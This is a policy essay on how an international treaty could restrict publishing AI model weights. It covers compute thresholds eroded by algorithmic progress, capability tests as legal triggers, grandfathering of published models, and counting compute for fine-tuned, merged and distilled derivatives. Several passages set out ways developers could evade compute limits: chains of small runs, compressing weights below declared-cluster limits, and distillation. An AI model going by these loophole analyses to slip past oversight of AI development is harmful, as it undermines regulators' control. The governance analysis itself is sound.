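Suppose a model takes C FLOP to train today, the legal threshold is L, and the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of r each year. After t years, a developer needs C / rᵗ FLOP, which drops to L when t = log(C/L) / log(r). If a model takes 10²⁵ FLOP and the threshold is 10²⁴, C/L is 10. At r = 3, t is 1 / 0.477, or about 2.1 years. At r = 6, a hypothetical rate included to show how sensitive the result is to the pace of progress, t is 1 / 0.778, or about 1.3 years.

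| Model to match | Training compute (FLOP) | Years until it fits under 10²⁴, at 3 times a year | At 6 times a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Hypothetical model | 10²⁵ | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Grok 4 (speculative estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5.7 | 3.5 |

If time is counted from each model's release, a developer could have matched GPT-4 by about the end of 2025 without exceeding the MIRI limit. Few people would worry about that today. The last row matters more because, on these figures, a developer could match a 2025 closed model in less than six years without exceeding the limit, while MIRI's researchers want a halt that could last decades.

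Progress can be uneven, too. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of average progress. Scher and colleagues worry most about jumps of this kind because they may come with little warning. Developers can also improve a model through post-training, without another large pre-training run, as Z.ai says it did with GLM-5.3.

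Drift would also undermine the limit on undeclared chips. At the threefold rate, in about two and a half years a single H100 could do what 16 can do now, and eventually ordinary consumer computers could too. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Their draft therefore restricts research into better training methods, which would slow the drift if the restriction worked, and lets officials lower the threshold.

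### Who may move the line

At the historical rate of progress, a compute threshold would have to fall to a third of its value each year to keep covering models of the same ability. If the parties reviewed it once a year, it could be three times too high by the time they met. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months, which would keep the error to about 20 percent.

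Miotti's treaty would adjust its limits more slowly. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the main limit, and in Article III they recognise that dangerous systems will need less compute over time, partly because of new prompting techniques. They would also negotiate to create an agency that could adjust both limits. The agency could lift the ban entirely if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

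In the MIRI draft, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, can change a limit for thirty days in an emergency. An extension needs the approval of the Executive Council, which decides by consensus and initially has only the United States and China as members. At the threefold yearly rate, drift over thirty days is only about 9 percent, so this power is useful mainly against a sudden jump.

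Suppose a new method cut training compute about sevenfold, as the transformer did. The Director-General could immediately lower the main limit from 10²⁴ to about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. If either country then refused its approval, the limit would return to 10²⁴, and a developer could train a model as capable as one that previously required 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The consensus rule protects against political pressure to relax the thresholds, as the draft's commentary says. But a fixed limit becomes looser as training methods improve, and the same rule lets either country prevent a lasting reduction.

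Two other provisions limit the damage. Runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, so a developer could not use the new method at that scale until the technical body added it to the list. The inspectors' approval rule also lets either country block individual runs, even when it cannot lower the threshold.

Officials would rely mainly on tests to learn whether models trained with a given amount of compute had become more capable. Under Article XIII of the draft, the technical body may evaluate models that developers have trained within the limits, and the results inform decisions about the thresholds. If models at 10²³ FLOP began to do what had previously taken 10²⁴, the body would have grounds to lower the thresholds. It could also retest old models if someone found a better way to prompt them. In the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend, the institutes that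 set the threshold would also revise it and decide how to count compute.

Because published weights can't be recalled, a threshold that is too high for a month may do more lasting harm than one that is too low. A treaty on releasing weights could therefore keep an emergency reduction in force until the council votes to reverse it, instead of letting it lapse.

### Tests as a legal trigger

Companies have more experience with capability thresholds than governments do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, counts twelve companies with published safety policies. The thresholds in these policies cover abilities such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, replicating without human help and automating AI research. The policies are voluntary, and companies do not always disclose the details. Özcan and colleagues note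 that Anthropic did not disclose the specific tests behind its warning about Opus 4. A treaty would need to state publicly which tests count and what result triggers the ban.

In biology, the easiest tests to run ask a model questions about laboratory work. Luca Righetti objects that a model which answers well cannot necessarily help a non-expert make a weapon. He suggests a randomised trial, in which only some non-experts have the model's help, as more persuasive evidence. If the others could use the internet and existing open models, the trial would also show what the new model added. But such a trial takes much longer than a set of questions, and a developer might have a newer model ready by the time it ended.

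Cyber tests can come closer to the real task, since a simulated network behaves much like a real one, but regulators must still choose what counts as success. On the 32-step simulated attack, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and finished once in ten attempts. A ban triggered by an average of 20 steps would have allowed its release, while one triggered by any complete attack would have stopped it. The second rule is probably closer to how an attacker thinks. If the true success rate were one in ten and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 22 times would have about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once. However, ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

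Testers can measure an AI agent's ability to do AI research by comparing it with human experts on the same tasks, as the 2024 benchmark RE-Bench does. This ability matters especially for compute thresholds because, Scher and colleagues warn, an AI able to automate much of AI development could find more efficient algorithms and so compensate for limits on hardware. Publishing such a model could speed up the drift in every other threshold.

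A test of the model as the developer made it understates what users can get from it. People who download the model can fine-tune it to give answers it refused in the test, train it on specialised material that the developer left out, or build software around it. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* cites a study in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times better than single agents on a test of cyber vulnerabilities. If a law set the limit at 40 percent success, a model that scored 10 percent on its own would fall well below it, but a team of agents using that model might reach 43 percent.

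Testers can partly correct for this by doing what a capable user would do. The fullest access that Scholefield and colleagues want for public bodies would let them fine-tune the model. But testers have only a few weeks or months, while the public has no time limit. This weakens Righetti's principle that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect. The principle seems sound for the model that was tested, but people who download the weights may end up using something quite different.

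Small changes to a prompt can alter a test score significantly, and some institutes may be able to closely examine only models developed in their own country. An international capability threshold would therefore require American and Chinese officials to accept each other's test results, or to agree on a third party that could test everyone's models.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched on 21 September with the backing of 22 leaders, asks states to explore creating an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (quoted in Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). The call does not specify the thresholds (Hindustan Times, 2026). Under the quoted wording, crossing one would lead to a meeting but would not stop a developer from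 publishing the model.

### Three difficult cases

Suppose a company trains a small protein-design model with 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The MIRI draft would not require a report, since the run uses half the compute of the monitoring threshold, and Article VIII encourages specialised research such as drug discovery. Miotti's lower threshold would cover the model, along with many harmless models of the same size. A capability threshold would cover it only if testers assessed the proteins it designs, because a model that produces protein sequences can't answer questions about laboratory methods.

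It is uncertain how much this gap matters now. Özcan and colleagues compare a National Academies report, which found that specialised biological tools could not yet produce pandemic pathogens on their own, with a RAND report, which warned that general language models were approaching expert level in biology. Both found that such work still took considerable human expertise. On a general index, the protein model would score far below any chatbot and pass easily, so a relative threshold would have to compare it with other published design tools. That comparison could still miss a danger if a public chatbot taught beginners to use the new tool.

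The second case is a model that can work through a problem in a long hidden text before it answers. Some models do this, and they solve harder problems if the user pays for more of that text. This computing happens after training, so none of the FLOP thresholds in the table clearly counts it. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether they should. Once a model's weights are published, the question makes almost no practical difference, because no regulator could add up the computing that people do on their own machines.

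Scher and colleagues regard the gains from longer thinking as an early sign that large training runs may matter less in future. A capability threshold handles these gains better, if the law fixes how much thinking the testers allow. A budget of $10 a question could give a very different result from a budget of $1,000, and falling computing costs would soon let more people afford the larger budget. A relative threshold also needs a fixed amount of thinking, because two models that tie on quick answers may perform differently when both have hours to work.

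Finally, a developer may train a model to just under the threshold. A model trained with 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP has practically the same abilities as one trained with 1.01 × 10²⁴, yet the MIRI draft would ban only the second. The draft reduces this problem by requiring approval for everything above 10²², but it is less clear about further training. The developer could add a post-training run of 9.9 × 10²², for a total of about 1.09 × 10²⁴, because Article IV caps each run and has no rule for adding runs together. Inspectors could refuse the second run, but only if they noticed that the total exceeded the cap and considered that a problem.

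Under a capability threshold, the permitted models closest to the limit are the most likely to cross it after a little fine-tuning. Regulators could leave a margin, as Scher and colleagues do with compute, by forbidding publication well before tests show the ability they fear. But a wide margin would block the release of many harmless models. A relative threshold would let a developer release a model slightly better than the best public one, and the next developer could then start from that model.

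## Models published before a treaty takes effect

Whatever threshold states set, some models will already exceed it when a treaty takes effect, and copies of some will be on private computers around the world. A treaty could exempt existing models, a practice known as grandfathering. The EU's AI Act did this in a limited way, giving developers of general-purpose models already on the market in August 2025 two more years to comply. Drafters must decide which models to exempt and whether states could enforce a rule on the rest.

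### What a rule can still reach

Regulators could aim a rule at the file, the companies that host it, the people who run it or the people who train it further. The file is the hardest to control. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and they take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Anyone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them in about three and a half hours and keep them on an ordinary hard drive. The download site may have a record of who downloaded the file, but not of who got a copy from those people.

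Hosts are easier to find because they are businesses with addresses, customers and bank accounts. Some, like Hugging Face, offer the file for download, while others run the model on their own computers and sell access to it. By the day the weights came out, seven such providers were selling access to Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Moonshot AI tries to control hosts through its licence, which requires a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months to get a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 commercially.

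Someone who runs a model at home doesn't use a hosting service, so regulators can only look for the hardware. Searching for hardware helps with the largest models, which need more of it than most people own. Further training also needs hardware, often a great deal, and a law can ban it without applying retroactively because it is a new act.

### From full exemption to recall

The most lenient option is to exempt published models completely. A US export rule of January 2025, which the government abandoned that May, controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP but exempted every published model. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best published one, on the reasoning that nobody would bother to steal them. A full exemption is simple and doesn't criminalize people for old downloads. But it also leaves developers a lawful supply of strong models to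 improve, as Z.ai says it improved GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3.

A stricter treaty could let people keep and run old models but limit further training of them. It could also set rules for hosts, for instance requiring download sites to remove the weights, or providers to log requests and block dangerous ones. Rules for providers would cover much of the use of a model the size of Kimi K3, because few people can run it themselves. They would do little about a model that runs on one desktop machine.

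The strictest option is recall. Miotti's ban on possession, as worded, amounts to a recall because it would also cover people who downloaded a model years earlier. The closest thing to a real trial came in 2023, when Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers and somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan within about a week. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but copies kept circulating and outsiders built new models on them. A government has stronger powers than a company with a copyright claim, but it also wouldn't know how many copies existed.

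| Option | Hosting the file | Running the model | Further training | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full exemption | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | The abandoned US export rule |
| Exemption for use only | Lawful | Lawful | Banned above a limit | Scher and colleagues |
| Duties on hosts | Restricted | Lawful on one's own machine | Depends on the rule | Could be added to a licensing plan |
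| Recall | Banned | Banned | Banned | Miotti, as worded |

A recall would also affect some users more than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the delay when a developer withholds an AI model that both attackers and defenders want. Each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. The baseline rates, which are assumed rather than measured, are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. Attackers then wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43, so withholding gives attackers a head start of about 0.4 years.

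Commey's model covers release decisions but extends easily to a recall. An attacker who ignores the order and keeps the file does not wait, while a defender who obeys still waits 1.43 years, so the attacker's head start more than triples. But the model also includes opportunists, who misuse an AI model only when access is easy, and a recall would stop many of them. Whether a recall did more good than harm would depend on which group causes more damage.

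### What MIRI chose

The MIRI draft lets people keep using old models, which Scher and colleagues think nobody could prevent, but restricts further training of them. It counts any training of a model created before the agreement took effect as post-training, even if the model has had only its first large training run, so the lower limit of 10²³ FLOP applies. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same rule.

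Scher and colleagues had a second reason to tolerate use, which was that the models existing in August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough that running them would bring superintelligence much closer. But the exemption covers whatever models exist on the day the agreement takes force, however capable they are. If that day came in 2028, people could go on using the models of 2028. Newer models now overtake published ones within months, but under a halt lasting decades the exempt models would remain among the strongest that anyone could have. Users could also get more out of them with better prompts, because the draft does not count techniques that leave a model's parameters unchanged as frontier methods.

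The number of exempt models keeps growing, and Scher and colleagues' count of 50 to 100 above their main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP dates from mid-2025. At about the same time, Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and 22 more that it could not rule out. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found at least 324 above 10²³ FLOP. The geometric midpoint of 33 and 324 is about 103, which suggests that the true number above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025 was near the top of Scher and colleagues' range or above it.

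The number today is probably well over 100, since new models add to it and none leave. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI limit, by the start of 2027. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Each year of negotiation therefore leaves more models to exempt, including more capable ones.

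The weights of most of the biggest models are not public, however. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list and have not published the weights of any of them. States won't face the problem of recalling these models unless somebody publishes the weights.

### Kimi K3 and the 16-chip limit

The MIRI draft puts one indirect limit on the use of old models through its hardware rules. A group of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s is a covered chip cluster and must be declared. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes. To run at full speed, a model's weights must fit in the chips' memory, so a model with weights larger than 1,280 gigabytes needs a covered cluster.

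Kimi K3 is large enough that running it would take a covered cluster. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI calls it the world's first open-source model in the 3-trillion class (Lv 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Developers often shorten each parameter to 4 bits to save space. At that size the weights take up 1,400 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of 17.5 H100s before the model had any working memory. The published file, at about 4.5 bits per parameter, would need 20. Notebookcheck suggests using a single Nvidia server with 1,440 gigabytes of chip memory, which would also be a covered cluster.

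The owner would have to declare the machine and keep it in a monitored facility. Governments would register the type and serial numbers of its chips and update the register at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues expect that some small clusters would have to move into larger data centres, and their owners would use them remotely. The owners would lose some of the privacy that makes open weights attractive. Monitoring would not stop anyone from running Kimi K3, because inspectors would look for prohibited activities such as large training runs. Using the model to plan a cyberattack from a declared data centre would not break the training rules.

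The hardware rule would not restrict a much smaller model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Its roughly 120 billion parameters take up about 60 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so it fits easily on one H100. Yet training it took about five times as much compute as the draft's main limit allows. The rule therefore restricts already published models according to how much memory they need, which is a poor guide to how dangerous they are.

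This result may not hold even for Kimi K3, because users can compress the weights further. At about 3.6 bits per parameter, the weights would fall below 1,280 gigabytes. According to Modem Guides (2026), a site that reviews home computing equipment, the smallest published version of the one-trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 takes up 340 gigabytes, or about 2.7 bits per parameter. At the same ratio, Kimi K3 would need about 950 gigabytes and fit on 12 H100s, few enough that nobody would have to declare them, though heavy compression usually makes a model somewhat less accurate.

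Ordinary computer memory offers another way to avoid the draft's limits, because the draft counts only memory attached to AI chips. A server with two terabytes of ordinary memory and one AI chip could hold the whole published file without being a covered cluster. It would be much slower because the processor has to wait for the data, so it could serve one patient user but not a company with thousands of customers. Modem Guides notes that memory prices rose sharply in 2026, which makes such a server more expensive.

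The version on the book's website has no memory test and counts only computing power. Nine chips as fast as an H100 but with twice the memory would hold Kimi K3 at 4 bits, and would have a little over half the computing power that triggers the rule. They would form a covered cluster under the draft by Scher and colleagues but not under the website version. Whichever version states adopted, they would have to revisit the limit as chips gained memory.

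### The rush before the deadline

Exempting models published before a treaty takes effect gives developers a reason to publish sooner. In August 1958, President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend nuclear tests from the end of October if the Soviet Union did the same. American scientists then carried out 37 tests at the Nevada site in September and October. A developer that expected a ban on publication could similarly rush to release a model, with less testing than it would otherwise have had.

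The MIRI exemption depends on when a model was created, which gives developers a reason to finish training runs before the deadline. The draft would not stop a company from uploading an old closed model later. An exemption for models *published* before the deadline would prevent this, but developers would rush to upload their models in time.

Companies that already publish their models would probably add little to a rush to release weights before a treaty takes effect. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in the same month it launched the model, so it had almost no backlog of unpublished models. Closed models are the bigger worry, although a company that earns money from hosted access would usually lose by giving its weights away. Releases would more likely come from a failing company with nothing left to protect, an employee who opposes the treaty, or a government that expects the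 limits to lock in its rivals' lead. Ordinary users could also rush to download published models, and would need only a few hours' warning.

States could shorten the warning that developers get before a ban. Treaties usually take years to come into force. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START treaty on nuclear arms in 1991, for example, and it took effect in 1994. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the general rules for treaties, lets states apply a treaty provisionally before then, so a ban on publication could start on the day of signature. Developers would probably still have some warning, because negotiations between the United States and China would be hard to hide. Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual path in five stages, beginning with joint declarations, which would give developers a long warning. They acknowledge a similar problem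 with hardware, since declaring chips in stages might give states more chances to hide them.

Under an interim freeze, states would agree to stop new releases while they negotiated. This would burden developers only modestly, because they could still publish their models if the talks failed. The Vienna Convention partly supports such a freeze, since a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose before it takes effect. But that duty begins only at signature and binds states, so governments would still have to order their companies to comply. Freezes can also collapse. The Soviet Union ended the nuclear test moratorium by resuming testing in September 1961, two years before the first test ban treaty.

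States could instead backdate the cut-off so that developers could not gain an exemption by rushing out a release. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in July 1968, recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. No state could gain that status by testing a bomb during the final negotiations. A ban on releasing weights could set the cut-off at the day talks opened and require hosts to remove anything published after it.

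The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a treaty to cover models published before it takes effect. Under Article 28, a treaty does not normally bind a state in relation to acts completed, or situations that had ended, before the treaty took effect for that state. A rule that punished a developer for an upload in 2026, before the treaty took effect, would therefore need explicit wording. Hosting the file after the treaty takes effect is a new act, and keeping a copy is a continuing situation, so a treaty may regulate both. A rule on hosting or keeping copies could use an earlier date to decide which models it covers.

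The nuclear example also shows the limits of a backdated cut-off. India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a device in 1974 and was not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state, but it still had the technology. Models released after the cut-off would likewise have no legal exemption, but people who had downloaded them would still have copies. The rule would discourage a company that wanted to keep selling access to its model, but not someone whose only aim was to release the weights.

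### Why existing weapons were easier to scrap

Arms-control treaties have often gone beyond restricting new weapons and required states to destroy existing ones. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed by name the warships to be scrapped. START required each side to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires members to declare their stocks and destroy them under inspection. Members also declared 97 production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them.

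Negotiating over existing weapons can be hard even when every party can see them. At the Washington Naval Conference, the United States proposed scrapping Japan's new battleship *Mutsu* as unfinished. Japan insisted that the ship was complete and kept it. In return, the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones. A treaty on weights could produce the same argument over a model that a developer in one country had trained but not yet released.

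The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to destroy their chemical weapons, but lets them leave in place those they buried on their territory before 1977 or dumped at sea before 1985. MIRI's exemption for published weights is similar, because in both cases the drafters exempted material that would be very hard to recover.

The comparison with earlier arms treaties fails because model weights are easy to copy. Replacing a scrapped warship takes years of visible work in a shipyard. If governments deleted 99 of every 100 copies of Kimi K3, anyone with a remaining copy could replace the deleted ones in an afternoon. Inspectors can watch a warship being cut up, but they can't confirm that a deleted file was the last copy. The earlier treaties also dealt mostly with weapons that governments owned, whereas published weights are held by whoever downloaded them, often anonymously and in countries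 that might never join a treaty.

Closed models have few owners, most of them known, and each owner has kept its weights in a limited number of places. A treaty could name every closed model above the threshold in an annex, as the naval treaty named ships, and forbid its owner to publish it or pass it on. Inspectors still couldn't prove that no extra copy existed, but the owners already have reasons to guard their weights from competitors.

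## Fine-tuned, merged and distilled versions

An annex of named models would settle how a treaty treats those models, but people keep making new ones from them. Alibaba's Qwen series alone has 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), a policy paper from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. A treaty therefore has to define when a derivative is a new model and whose compute counts toward its total.

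Whether a fine-tuned model's compute includes its original training can determine whether the model is legal. Suppose someone fine-tunes DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, with another 10²⁰ FLOP. If only the new compute counts, the result falls below the lowest threshold in any of the drafts. If the original training counts too, the result is about three times the main limit in the MIRI draft. The first method would let people improve an old model indefinitely in small steps. Under the second, a law firm that fine-tuned an exempt model to draft contracts would have produced an illegal model.

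Scher and colleagues used Epoch AI's data for their compute estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, its database counts the pre-training of any base model in a model's total compute and lists fine-tuning in a separate column.

### What counts as a training run

The MIRI draft regulates training runs, so it doesn't need to define a new model. Scher and colleagues define a run by whether it optimises parameters "using gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Fine-tuning normally uses gradient-based methods, which calculate how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the model's errors and then adjust the parameters accordingly. The draft's limits on post-training apply to each fine-tuning run separately, however much compute went into the model it started from.

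It is less clear whether merging counts as training. To average two models of 120 billion parameters each, a computer adds each pair of corresponding numbers and halves the result. It doesn't measure errors or compare alternatives, so on a plain reading it isn't optimising anything and merging isn't a training run. This hardly matters for a compute limit, though, because merging the two models takes about 2.4 × 10¹¹ operations, some 40 billion times fewer than the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP.

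An evolutionary search over merges probably counts as a training run under the draft's definition. The program tests models merged in many different ratios, keeps the best ones, varies their ratios and repeats. A developer could argue that the search adjusts a few dozen ratios and not the parameters, but this seems a weak defence because the ratios determine the parameters. The search would use little compute. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text) it produces, so testing 500 candidate merges of the same size on 1,000 questions, at 1,000 tokens per answer, would take about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The draft would not require anyone to report a search of that size.

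Distillation involves a training run, because the student model learns from examples like any other model. But the draft counts only that run toward the total. It leaves out the teacher's training, which was a separate run, possibly by another company in another country.

For example, in January 2025 DeepSeek presented six smaller open models that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 worked answers written by its R1 model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token processed. If the answers averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek trained on them three times, the 32-billion-parameter model needed about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a quarter of the monitoring threshold. Training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 1,700 times as much.

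Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* identifies the same gap in existing compute metrics and two related ones. These metrics also omit the computing a developer uses to have one model write training data for another, and the computing used for reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

The MIRI draft partly closes these gaps for training runs above the monitoring threshold, because inspectors could see that another model had generated the training data and refuse the run. Inspectors would not see the training of a student model the size of DeepSeek's, because it would fall below the threshold.

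### Many small runs

If the MIRI draft agreement took effect, twenty groups could train one exempt model further in succession, each adding 9 × 10²¹ FLOP and publishing the result for the next. Every run would stay under the monitoring threshold, so nobody would have to report it. Together the runs would add 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly twice what the draft allows in a single post-training run. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, a group with 16 H100s, the most anyone may keep undeclared, would need about six and a half days for its share, and all twenty runs would take a little over four months.

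Merging might shorten this. All twenty groups could start from the same model in the same week and average the resulting weights at the end. The gains might not survive averaging, but if they did, the groups would have split the training of one model across twenty sites.

Article IV doesn't stop this, since it caps each run separately. Article VIII restricts research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds", and into decentralised training that would let developers work outside monitored facilities. That might cover somebody who designed the parallel scheme, but it would not obviously cover the chain, because people fine-tune each other's models all the time with existing methods. If one company ran all twenty steps, a regulator could reasonably call them a single "computational process", but that argument is much weaker if twenty strangers ran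 them with no common plan.

A proposal by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, does add them up. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* (2025) defines a model's training compute through a "compute causal graph", meaning every computation that could have changed the model's output if its result had been different. Aguirre applies this recursively:

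- A fine-tuned model's total is the compute of the original, plus the fine-tuning, plus whatever it took to prepare the data.
- A distilled model's total includes the training of the teacher as well as the student.
- Trial models that a human looked at and discarded do not count.

Aguirre does not mention merging, but the definition seems to cover it, since changing either parent model would change the merged one. If both parents were fine-tuned from the same base model, the base's compute would presumably count only once, because the graph is a set of computations.

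Aguirre's way of counting would include the twenty groups' additions, but his limit is 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's. The chain's final model would be far below that unless the original was already close to it. A treaty would need Aguirre's way of counting and a limit closer to MIRI's to stop the chain.

### What European and Californian law count

Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025, someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes a "provider", with legal duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, describes the one-third figure as a proxy for whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

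Modifiers often can't find out how much compute was used to train the original model. In that case they use a fallback figure of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for other models. The first figure, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is more than DeepSeek used to train V3.

A modifier who crosses the threshold takes on limited duties, mainly documenting the new training and its data and having a copyright policy. If the model poses systemic risk, however, the modifier must meet all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

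By contrast, anything the original developer does to a model after the large pre-training run is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). This suits the AI Act because the developer remains responsible throughout, but it would work badly in a publication ban that exempted old models. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 is GLM-5.2 with more post-training, so a treaty that used this definition and exempted GLM-5.2 would also exempt GLM-5.3 and any successor built on the same base.

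American rules have moved towards counting all the compute used to develop a model. The 2023 executive order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe how a company could have exploited this ambiguity by training a model to just under the threshold, then continuing to train it on general data instead of training a larger one from scratch. Two stages of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would bring the total to 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP with no single run over the threshold. They recommended counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute.

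California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, closes that gap for a single company. Its threshold is also 10²⁶ FLOP, and the total includes the original run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer carries out later. But the law's duties apply only to developers that have themselves used that much compute, so they would not apply to twenty groups that each did a small part.

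The table shows how much an outsider could add to a model before each rule applied. Beyond that amount, the European rule brings duties, the 15 percent rule adds the fine-tuning to the model's total, and the MIRI limit is a ban.

| Original model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU, one third | Pistillo and Villalobos, 15 percent | MIRI draft, per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hypothetical small model | 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² | 1.5 × 10²² | 10²³ |
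| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 4.5 × 10²³ | 10²³ |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 8.7 × 10²³ | 10²³ |

The MIRI limit is the loosest for small models and by far the strictest for large ones, and the gap widens as the original model gets larger. A proportional rule becomes more permissive as the starting model gets more capable, but a treaty about dangerous models should become stricter. The twenty groups' combined total is only 6 percent of V3's training compute, too little to trigger either proportional rule.

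### How much ability a small run adds

The case for ignoring small modifications depends on their having small effects. Pistillo and Villalobos compared fine-tuned models with their originals in three model families from 2021 and 2022. Two families were fine-tuned to follow instructions and the third on mathematics, in every case with less than a tenth of the original compute. Fine-tuning could make a large difference on narrow tasks, but general ability usually changed little. They estimate that fine-tuning must use 14.4 percent of the original compute to improve general performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 percent, and they base their 15 percent rule on this figure. They caution that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed for this purpose.

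By that measure the MIRI limit looks very cautious, because 10²³ FLOP is about 3 percent of V3's training compute. It looks less cautious in light of later work on models that reason at length before answering. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 questions, with worked answers from one of Google's hosted Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The original model solved 8 of 30 problems from a hard American school mathematics contest, and the new one solved 15, or 17 when the researchers forced it to think for longer. The score on graduate-level science questions rose from 49 percent to about 60 percent.

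At MIRI's assumed chip speed, 26 minutes on 16 H100s comes to about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1/400 of the monitoring threshold. Any compute limit low enough to cover this run would also have covered hobbyists. But the contest has only 30 problems, and the original model had probably already learned much of the relevant mathematics, so the training may mainly have taught it to apply what it had learned.

DeepSeek's experiment separates the effect of the teacher from that of extra training. Its 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6 percent on the same contest, against 79.8 percent for R1. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model of the student's size by reinforcement learning, without R1's answers, and it scored 47 percent. Most of the teacher's skill at these problems had passed to a model about a twentieth of its size. Both results concern mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and they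 don't show that practical skills in biology or hacking would transfer as easily.

How well a compute threshold works depends partly on how much training a developer can save by starting from someone else's model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar forms of reuse can cut training compute by up to about tenfold. With a tenfold saving, a student model trained at MIRI's main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could match a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train from scratch. Algorithmic progress has historically taken about two years to produce a saving that large. They estimate a smaller saving, between 20 and 76 percent, for model expansion, where a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it.

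### The dispute over distilling American models

Distillation became a dispute between governments in 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. In September the US National Security Agency and other agencies warned of "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese firms. The Manhattan Institute, which reports both statements, adds that Chinese laboratories used fraudulent accounts to access the American models. The institute, which is arguing for a policy to counter the Chinese lead in open weights, treats the matter as settled despite the companies' denials.

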